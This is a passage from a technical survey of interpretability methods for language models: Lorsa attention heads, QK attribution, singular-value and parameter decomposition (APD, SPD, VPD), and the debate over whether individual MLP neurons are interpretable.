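### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

If a model's own heads mix functions together, researchers can train a substitute layer with far more heads and let only a few act at a time. Jermyn and colleagues tried this and found some interpretable heads, but could not get the training to work well. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got further with a design called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads a single number from each position, averages these numbers using its attention weights, and writes the result along one fixed direction:

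$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ contribute to the output at each token. Training minimises the mean squared difference between this output and that of the original layer. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads of each layer, with 128 active per token.

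The QK side is less finely divided. Accuracy dropped sharply when He and colleagues made the queries and keys smaller than in the original heads, and giving every Lorsa head its own full-sized QK circuit would have taken too many computing resources. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 Lorsa heads therefore shares one QK circuit. Such a group is nearly an ordinary head whose 64 output dimensions can switch on separately, so each layer of the substitute has the equivalent of roughly 96 ordinary heads instead of 12.

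Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known ones. They include induction heads for particular words, successor heads, copy-suppression heads and "attention sinks", which attend to the start of the text. One handles induction only for "you", in contexts such as "thank you", and draws almost equally on two of the original heads. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of Lorsa heads and then used them to predict the heads' activity. These predictions were about as accurate as those for SAE features. They were better in six comparisons, worse in three and not clearly different in 15.

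In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found a family of heads for arithmetic. Given "36+62=", six of them bring the two numbers to the final position, and each supplies only a partial clue:

| Number | Clues from three heads |
|---|---|
| 36 | Between 27 and 43; last digit 4, 5 or 6; last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | Last digit 2; between 55 and 99; between 38 and 63 |

Only 36 fits the first set of clues, and only 62 fits the second. Even a head with a single output direction may have no simple description. One such head picks out a last digit of 2 in addition, but in multiplication it responds only when the second number is 2 or 12.

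He and colleagues compared these small heads with the model's own by counting how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. These results suggest that attention superposition is common but far from universal, though Lorsa may not divide up the layer the way the model does.

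Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained. Its errors tended to occur on the same tokens as those of an SAE trained on the same layer, so both methods may be missing the same thing. Most Lorsa heads were inactive, and early attempts failed to find pairs of heads that work together across layers, as previous-token and induction heads do.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows how large a unit of attention should be. Lorsa heads have one output direction each, so they split induction into many word-specific pieces, though induction could equally be called a single function. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size by grouping features that used the same mixture of heads, since these share an attention pattern and differ only in what they move. The group sizes followed a smooth power law with no obvious cutoff, whereas the researchers had expected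 many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying.

### Why a head attends where it does

An SAE on attention outputs shows what a layer has written, but not why its heads attended where they did. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain this by learning pairs of query and key features, in which each query feature could interact only with its matching key feature. The method relied almost entirely on roughly a thousand induction features, and it could not easily reproduce the attention patterns with a reasonable number of active features.

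Three months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues took a simpler approach, now known as QK attribution, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They trained ordinary SAEs on the residual stream and allowed every query feature to interact with every key feature. The attention score is then the same sum over feature pairs that HeadVis uses, $s = \sum_{a,b} z_a z'_b\, m_{ab} + r$, where $z_a$ and $z'_b$ are the features' strengths and $m_{ab}$ is how strongly the head's QK circuit links them. The remainder $r$ contains the terms that involve constants or the SAE's errors, which makes the sum exact.

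Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two independent reasons for the relevant heads to attend to "Sue": it follows "Mary", and it is part of an aunt's name. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Feature at the second "Mary" (strength) | Feature at "Sue" (strength) | $m_{ab}$ | Contribution |
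|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | Follows "Mary" (3) | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| "Mary" (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Follows "Mary" (3) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The four terms add up to 7.4, and most of that comes from matching "Mary" with the word after it.

The attention a position receives depends on the scores at all other positions as well as its own, because the softmax normalizes across them. If the text also mentioned "Aunt Mary Lou" and "Lou" had the same score as "Sue", "Sue" could receive at most half of the head's attention, even though the table would be the same. The method can list the terms at every position, but researchers still have to look for the important competing positions by hand.

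Interventions support the explanations in several cases. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only from the input to the QK circuits of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other aunts' names. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, or fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

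### Directions inside a single head

Researchers can also divide a head without training a dictionary. Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each piece links one input direction to one output direction with strength $\sigma_k$, and the directions on each side are at right angles to each other. In GPT-2 small, a head's OV matrix has 64 such pieces. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, gave every piece in the model's heads and MLPs a weight $m_k$ between 0 and 1. They trained these weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original while penalising their total:

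$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

Here $p$ and $p_m$ are the predictions of the original and the weighted model, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is.

On the missing-name task, a reduced model with about 9% of the pieces gave the right name on 70% of prompts, compared with 79% for the full model. The heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified tended to keep the highest weights. Results were worse on a task that requires an answer larger than a number in the prompt. With just under 5% of the pieces left, the reduced model's prediction matched the full model's only a third of the time.

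Ahmad, Joshi and Modi then examined L9H6, one of the three name movers. One direction responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of the text than to later ones. Another gave positive values to names and negative values to action words such as "went". A third picked out names and often responded more strongly to their first mention. They conclude that the head performs several independent computations.

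That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two of the three directions concern names, so they could be parts of one name-moving job. The researchers described each direction by what activates it, and they acknowledge that they have not established its causal role. Their method also forces the directions to be at right angles, though the model's actual functions need not be. The evidence is stronger for choosing between "he" and "she", where changing the strength of particular directions reliably flipped the prediction.

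The outputs of whole attention layers also turn out to use relatively few directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank. Let $p_k$ be the $k$-th singular value of a large table of activations, divided by the sum of them all. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Four equally strong directions have an effective rank of 4, but if one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the effective rank is only 2.6. Across several model families, the effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the prediction quality lost by removing that output entirely.

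The heads of a layer have room to write to separate subspaces, but these measurements suggest that the subspaces overlap. Wang, Ge and colleagues connect this overlap with attention superposition. Overlap is compatible with superposition but doesn't establish it, because two heads can write in the same direction for unrelated reasons.

The low effective rank causes problems for SAEs. An SAE normally starts with random feature directions, and many of them point where attention outputs barely vary. In an SAE with a million features trained on Llama-3.1-8B, 87% of the features never activated. Wang, Ge and colleagues reduced this to under 1% by initialising the features inside the active subspace and using an optimiser that updates only the features in use. Initialising inside the subspace also activated many Lorsa heads that had been inactive. It is still unclear why low rank goes with inactive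 features, but at least some of the inactivity came from the training method rather than the model.

### Why the head is still a useful first unit

The head is still a useful unit despite these alternatives, because studying it requires no extra training and ablating it involves no reconstruction error. Kamath and colleagues also rejected some substitutes for attention because the substitutes' errors built up from layer to layer.

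Heads that look redundant can have different jobs, too. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5. Kissane and colleagues suspected from the heads' SAE features that L5H1 needs a longer match, completing "A B C … A B" with C, while L5H5 mostly needs only one matching token. To test this, they found real examples of the longer pattern and replaced the second "A" with a random token. L5H1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43, a difference that averaging the two heads together would have hidden.

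Some heads seem to apply the same operation to different kinds of material. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so if they don't, as when the text says red. Kamath and colleagues replaced the feature for yellow with the one for red in the queries of these heads, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A list of features would show bananas and sums as unrelated, but the heads' QK circuits suggest a general check for whether two things match. Researchers do not yet know how far this check extends.

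There is also a mathematical reason to treat heads as real divisions. Their outputs are summed, so researchers can regroup them freely, but each head has its own softmax and therefore its own attention pattern. Lorsa's accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer separate QK circuits than the original layer had heads.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* offers an explanation of why a model needs so many patterns, even if each token has only one other token to attend to. Suppose there are $m$ items, each with one target, and the model represents them as vectors of only $d$ numbers, with $d$ much smaller than $m$. The vectors overlap, so a query meant for one target also partly matches others. In a head that handles $B$ of the items with keys of size $d_k$, the score for the right target grows in proportion to $d_k$, while the noise from overlap is roughly

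$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

To keep the noise below the signal, a head that handles $B$ items needs a key size $d_k$ at least proportional to $(B/d)^2 \log m$. A single head that handles all $m$ items therefore needs a key size of about $(m/d)^2 \log m$. If $m/d$ heads handle $d$ items each, every head needs only about $\log m$, for a total of $(m/d)\log m$. With 512 items and 64 dimensions, the single head needs about eight times the total key size of the smaller heads.

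In experiments, the smallest total key size that worked was close to the one given by the formula for many heads, and the best number of heads rose with $m/d$. Several heads also did better than one in a single-layer transformer that used GPT-2's token vectors. The calculation for one head assumes the head is built in a particular way, so a single head with a better design might do better.

The capacity argument gives a reason for a model to have many heads, but not for each head to have one job. The mathematical construction can assign any $d$ items to the same head, even if they are unrelated. A head could therefore be a real division of the model's computation and still be polysemantic.

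## Splitting the weights themselves into working parts

Researchers use Lorsa and sparse autoencoders to look for better units than heads, but both methods train a substitute for part of the model, and the substitute may not work the way the original does. Parameter decomposition reduces this risk by working with the model's own weights. Researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, and look for a sum in which any given input needs only a few pieces and the rest can be removed.

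The pieces are usually rank-one matrices, which have the form $uv^\top$. Multiplying such a matrix by a vector $x$ gives $(v^\top x)\,u$, so the piece reads one number from $x$, along $v$, and writes that multiple of $u$. The full matrix is

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces fail to cover. In singular value decomposition, the directions have to be at right angles, so a 768-by-768 matrix has at most 768 pieces. Parameter decomposition drops that rule and allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which it needs if the matrix handles features in superposition. Any matrix can be written as such a sum in endlessly many ways, so the results depend on the criteria for choosing one.

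### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They wanted the shortest accurate description of what a network does on each input. A neuron-by-neuron description is accurate but needlessly long if each neuron takes part in several jobs. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. If we list the network's weights as one long vector, a single vector of the same length should hold that fact. Removing that vector should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

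They used their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), to search for such vectors in three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. For each input, APD estimated every component's effect from gradients, kept the $k$ components with the largest effects, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms, including some that crossed layers. But each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took a thousand times the network's memory. APD also worked only for a narrow range of settings, including $k$. Its gradient estimates can be badly wrong, as in attribution patching.

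In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the full-size components with rank-one pieces that each belong to one matrix. A piece of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store instead of 589,824. They also trained a function to predict how far each piece could be removed on a given input, and tested its predictions by removing random amounts. The method worked on toy networks where APD had failed. However, it splits a mechanism with several ranks or layers into several pieces, which researchers then have to group.

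Random removals were too weak a test for language models, because the average removal can do little harm while particular combinations do a lot. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added a search for the most damaging combinations. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and came mainly from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

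### "Removable together" and "removable in any combination"

VPD splits a model's weights into pieces that have to meet four requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights. As few of them as possible should matter on any given input, and removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output. Each piece should also be simple.

The requirement about combinations is much stricter than it may sound. Suppose piece A adds 2 to a logit, piece B subtracts 2, and everything else contributes 5:

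| | B kept | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A kept | 5 | 7 |
| A removed | 3 | 5 |

Removing both A and B leaves the logit at 5, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would pass even if A and B were among them. Removing just one of them changes the logit, so VPD has to count both as important.

The weaker test would even accept a decomposition that has nothing to do with the network. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one component for each text in the training data, which gives the right output on that text and is labelled unimportant on all others. These components form a lookup table, but they would pass because the output is always right when only the matching component is present. The stronger test would reject them because it requires the output to stay right when any combination of the unimportant components is present too, and the components for other texts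 would spoil it.

The stricter test can still miss redundant mechanisms. If mechanisms A and B can each supply the answer alone, a decomposition can mark A as important and B as unimportant, because B can be removed as long as A stays. Self-repair makes this a realistic concern, and Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) warn in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that parameter decomposition could lose mechanisms this way.

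### How VPD finds the pieces

VPD uses a second network, the causal-importance function, to predict which pieces matter at each token position. For each piece $c$, it outputs a number $g_c$ between 0 (removable) and 1 (needed). This network is a transformer that takes as input the model's activations from every layer and position. Its listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, compared with 28 million in the matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues used it to decompose. Researchers can test the pieces without it, but the claim that few pieces matter on a given input depends on its predictions.

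These predictions limit how much of each piece a test may remove. The fraction that stays, called the mask, is

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A piece with $g_c = 1$ always stays whole, while a piece with $g_c = 0$ can have any mask from 0 to 1. The masked pieces replace the original matrix, with different masks at each token position, and training penalises any change in the model's predictions.

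Nobody can try every value of $r_c$, so VPD draws some at random and finds others by gradient ascent, which adjusts them step by step to do as much damage as possible. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all token positions in a batch of text, where the exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Leaving out scaling constants, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 L_{\text{random}} + \tfrac12 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_1 \sum_c s_c + \beta_2 \sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c) + \beta_3 \lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

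The first two terms are KL divergences between the original predictions and those under the two sets of masks. The $\beta_1$ term keeps the number of important pieces low. The $\beta_3$ term shrinks the remainder $\Delta$, which always counts as unimportant, so that it can't contain any of the computation.

The $\beta_2$ term encourages simplicity. Rank one is not simple enough by itself, because two unrelated pieces that write in the same direction add up to another rank-one matrix:

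$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1+v_2)^\top$$

If two pieces are never needed at once, merging them adds no penalty under the $\beta_1$ term. The $\beta_2$ term, however, penalizes frequent use slightly more. If each piece is fully needed at four positions, this penalty is $2 \times 4\log_2 5 = 18.6$ when they are separate and $8\log_2 9 = 25.4$ when they are merged, so training favors keeping them separate.

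An unlimited search for damaging masks would be an unfair test of a decomposition. If 1,000 unused pieces each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, their effects mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.3 in either direction. But a mask that removed all the negative ones would raise the logit by about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate VPD with masks that are the same for every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise on a single text. They don't know how much robustness a decomposition should have.

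### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers with six heads each, and was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues left the table of token vectors alone and decomposed the other 28 million parameters, which form 24 matrices. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 mattered at each token position, or about nine per matrix.

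They repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many pieces available. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their available features, often by splitting a broad feature into several narrow ones.

The pieces reproduced the model's behaviour only partly:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of original training compute |
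|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 only | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Importance above 0.5 only | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far into its original training the model had the same loss. The rise from 2.71 to 2.84 is large by this measure, because the model had already reached 2.84 after 27% of its training. Random masks do better than keeping only the important pieces because they leave about half of each unimportant piece in place. These figures are not unusually poor. When a sparse autoencoder replaced one layer of GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

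The adversarial results are worse. After a 20-step search for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. Little of the original behaviour can remain at 25.3. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are therefore essential to the model, so VPD meets its requirement about combinations only under fairly weak attacks. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is achievable.

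### Attention behaviour that crosses heads

VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of a whole attention layer, so a single piece can extend over all its heads. If $c$ runs over the query pieces and $d$ over the key pieces, then head $h$ scores position $j$ from position $i$, before scaling, as

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,d} (v_c^\top x_i)\,\big(u_c^{h\top} R_{i-j}\, u_d^h\big)\,(v_d^\top x_j)$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that encodes the distance between the positions. The outer factors show what a pair of pieces responds to, which is the same in every head. Only the middle factor differs between heads, and it determines how strongly each head reacts to the pair and at what distance.

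Bushnaq and colleagues examined layer 1 (counting from 0), where L1H1 is a previous-token head that puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. Several other heads in the layer also favour recent tokens. Query piece 316 and key piece 329 appear to produce this behaviour in all these heads. Both pieces matter on nearly every token, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in most of the heads. Removing query piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

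The heads may still have different functions, because their OV circuits mostly read from parts of the residual stream that overlap no more than expected by chance. One head can read only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads together could carry more information about the previous token than one could. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak.

Query piece 316 also works with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "and". This pair directs attention to the most recent boundary in the text, at short range in some heads and at long range in L1H4. The model could use it to close brackets or detect whether a token is inside a quotation. L1H1 takes part in both behaviours, as one would expect from attention superposition. Removing query piece 316 should disturb both behaviours, so pairs of pieces are the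 best candidates for modules here.

A third behaviour occurs mainly in head L1H3, with a smaller contribution from L1H5. Query piece 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". Key piece 218 responds to "it", and key piece 485 mostly to "there" and "here". Together they make the heads attend from the verb back to the earlier word, as in "it is" or "there seems". Piece 308 also responds to the verb in "she was", but this usually doesn't matter because no key piece matches it. The mechanism is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

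### Tracing and editing the pieces

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that could make this prediction and found six, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895 when used alone. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote pronouns. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when the researchers restored some of the other pieces in a combination chosen to damage the prediction. They then repeated the search with this kind of test included and found a set of 150 pieces that kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of test.

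The six pieces can produce "her" but can't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have this problem, because researchers tested them by removing everything else at once. The three-edge circuit for the missing-name task in GPT-2 may be an example.

Because each piece has one read direction and one write direction, researchers can edit it by hand. Six pieces in the MLP of layer 2 respond to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and respond little or not at all to colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues took one of them and replaced its write direction $u$ with one that promotes the letter "o":

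$$W' = W - \left(u + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\right)v^\top$$

where $u_o$ is the direction that raises the logit of "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this piece reads a negative number when it is active. The edited model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces (":o").

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. When trained on ten examples, LoRA interfered less than the hand edit with the text around emoticons but more with text in general. With 947 examples, it interfered less with both. They chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to handle only emoticons, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

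Vigouroux and Sharkey made more precise edits with a version of the method that needs less compute. It decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder. They applied it to a 12-layer model on two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They found 248 pieces. Removing some of them affected only the numpy line, and removing others affected only the pandas line, which is a double dissociation. Removing these pieces erased both completions and left predictions on other text almost unchanged.

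They then swapped the write directions within two pairs of these pieces, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Most other predictions barely changed. The pieces weren't trained to be swapped, so this is good evidence that they read and write what the researchers thought. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge, though, that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

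For a broader target, the researchers extracted the pieces that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. The resulting 1,638 pieces predicted CSS roughly as the original model did, but failed on English and Python. Many of them also serve other kinds of text, so deleting them all would impair the model on more than CSS. A few were more specific, including one for indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing one of these impaired CSS but left other languages intact.

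### How far the pieces depend on the method

In their main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. That comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output. When both trained on the final output, VPD lost its advantage. Transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

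However, those transcoders had been trained on clean activations from the original model. When their inputs included errors from transcoders in earlier layers, they and others trained the same way raised the loss by about 3. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all the tests, so it reproduces the model less accurately than the best transcoders, but its accuracy holds up better when conditions change.

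VPD also finds rather different pieces on each run. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece from one run with the most similar piece from another. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained pieces. Transcoders trained on one layer at a time scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a piece with one clear job is a possible module, but another run might not find it.

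The pieces VPD finds also depend on the choice of simplicity penalty. When the $\beta_2$ term is too weak, VPD tends to produce fewer pieces, each with more unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and describe rank and frequency of use as stand-ins for one. A piece that looks polysemantic could therefore reflect the penalty as much as the model.

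In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader objected that VPD depends on pieces that matter for only a few tokens, whereas circuits behind deception might be active much more often. The reply cited the previous-token pair, which VPD found even though it matters for almost every token, but conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

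The same post described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for larger models. Later results make this doubtful for VPD in its current form. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model. They gave a language model five text examples, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick out the one that didn't. For VPD's pieces, it was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

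Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62% on the same matrix, and they also applied it to a matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model. It ties each piece to the kind of feature a sparse autoencoder finds, and is trained on the matrix's output instead of the whole model's. But it drops the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because they found that VPD's training terms for this had mixed or negative effects. The resulting pieces are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to expect that removing one will leave the model's other functions unchanged.

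## Single neurons in the MLP layers

An MLP neuron is already part of the model, whereas researchers have to train sparse-autoencoder features, Lorsa heads and parameter components before they can study them. But most of the field stopped using neurons as its unit of analysis around 2023, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2025 and 2026 several groups argued that this was a mistake, and the dispute is unresolved.

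### What a neuron reads and writes

A neuron in GPT-2 has one vector to read with and one to write with. Let $k_n$ be row $n$ of the matrix $W_1$ and $v_n$ column $n$ of $W_2$. The formula for the whole MLP layer is then a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_n \sigma(k_n^\top h + b_n)\, v_n + b_2$$

Each neuron measures how far the residual stream points along $k_n$, passes that number through the nonlinearity, and adds the resulting multiple of $v_n$ to the stream. In 2021, Geva and colleagues compared this to a key-value memory. The key $k_n$ matches some pattern in the text, and the value $v_n$ makes certain next tokens more likely. For example, a neuron whose key matches "keep … in" could have a value that promotes "mind".

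Most current models use a gated design called SwiGLU, which gives each neuron two vectors to read with:

$$a_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n^\top h)\,(u_n^\top h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The neuron then adds $a_n v_n$ to the stream. Suppose $u_n^\top h$ is −2. If $g_n^\top h$ is 4, the gate is open, so SiLU gives 3.93 and the activation $a_n$ is −7.9. If $g_n^\top h$ is −4, SiLU gives −0.07 and the activation is only 0.14. Because activations can be strongly negative, a neuron can either add its output vector or subtract it. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles, and each can have its own function.

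SwiGLU also makes it harder to say when a neuron is off. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) examined Meta's OPT models, in which a neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its input is negative. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter version, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large, varied collection of text, and many of the others detected particular tokens or short phrases. In a SwiGLU model, nearly every neuron has a nonzero output on every token, so researchers must decide which activations are too weak to count.

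### Why researchers turned to learned dictionaries

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in an image model, Inception v1. In 2023, Anthropic cited it as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls two results from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

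If superposition is why a neuron responds to several features, the mixture is close to arbitrary, and studying the neuron directly won't reveal much. Researchers therefore trained dictionaries to separate the features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) scaled sparse autoencoders to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which showed that the approach works on commercial models as well as toy ones.

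The dictionaries also have problems. Enlarging one tends to split broad features. A single feature for dogs might become separate features for poodles and terriers, and nothing indicates which division the model uses. A general feature can also stop responding where a narrower one responds instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with L might not respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Barez and colleagues list both problems, which they call splitting and absorption, along with instability across seeds. The seed sets the random numbers that training starts from, so two dictionaries trained on the same activations can contain different features.

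In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested whether SAE features distinguish the meanings of words such as "bank". In dictionaries for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18–36% of the features active on such words did not distinguish their meanings, and a GPT-2 dictionary four times as large did hardly any better. One feature had an automatic label describing intensifying adjectives and adverbs, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs and responded about equally to different senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick".

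Dictionaries also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best SAEs then available into a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. According to the technology podcast Latent Space, SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on the raw activations in practical tasks such as detecting hallucinations or harmful intent.

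A readable label proves little by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The same caution applies to descriptions of neurons.

### Circuits built from neurons

Part of the case against neurons relied on an unfair comparison. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which are not neurons because each one sums contributions from every neuron in the layer. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect training to align functions with neurons. That reason doesn't apply to the output coordinates.

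Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". They scored each unit by its estimated effect on this difference, kept the highest-scoring units, and replaced all the others with their averages. They also removed only the selected units to check that the difference disappeared. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, but somewhat larger than those made of SAE features.

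A better way of scoring the units, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers when it computes gradients. For example, SiLU is $z$ times a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$, and RelP holds that number constant. RelP needs one backward pass, while the integrated-gradients method it was compared with used ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. Another task required the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the answer.

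These tasks are simple and use template sentences. The results also show only that a circuit can be small, not that each neuron in it has only one function. A neuron that helps with verb agreement in these tasks could also help with recipes in other text.

Other researchers have tried to interpret neurons mostly from the weights. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, started with first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely and depend little on content. As long as the type of text stays the same, the denominator of such a head's softmax barely changes, so one calibration text is enough to estimate it. Each nearby word then contributes a nearly fixed amount to the head's output, and one can calculate from the weights which words raise or lower a given neuron's activation. Gibson found hundreds of context-sensitive neurons this way.

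Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) take an approach between analyzing whole neurons and learning dictionaries. Multiplying a neuron's weights by the model's vocabulary matrix gives a score for every token. If the neuron represents one clear concept, a few tokens score very highly and the rest stay near zero, so the distribution of scores has high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, searches for rotations of a neuron's weights that maximize this kurtosis, which splits the neuron into several "vocabulary channels". It needs no text, but it relies on the assumption that many neurons need splitting.

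### Were the classic examples misread?

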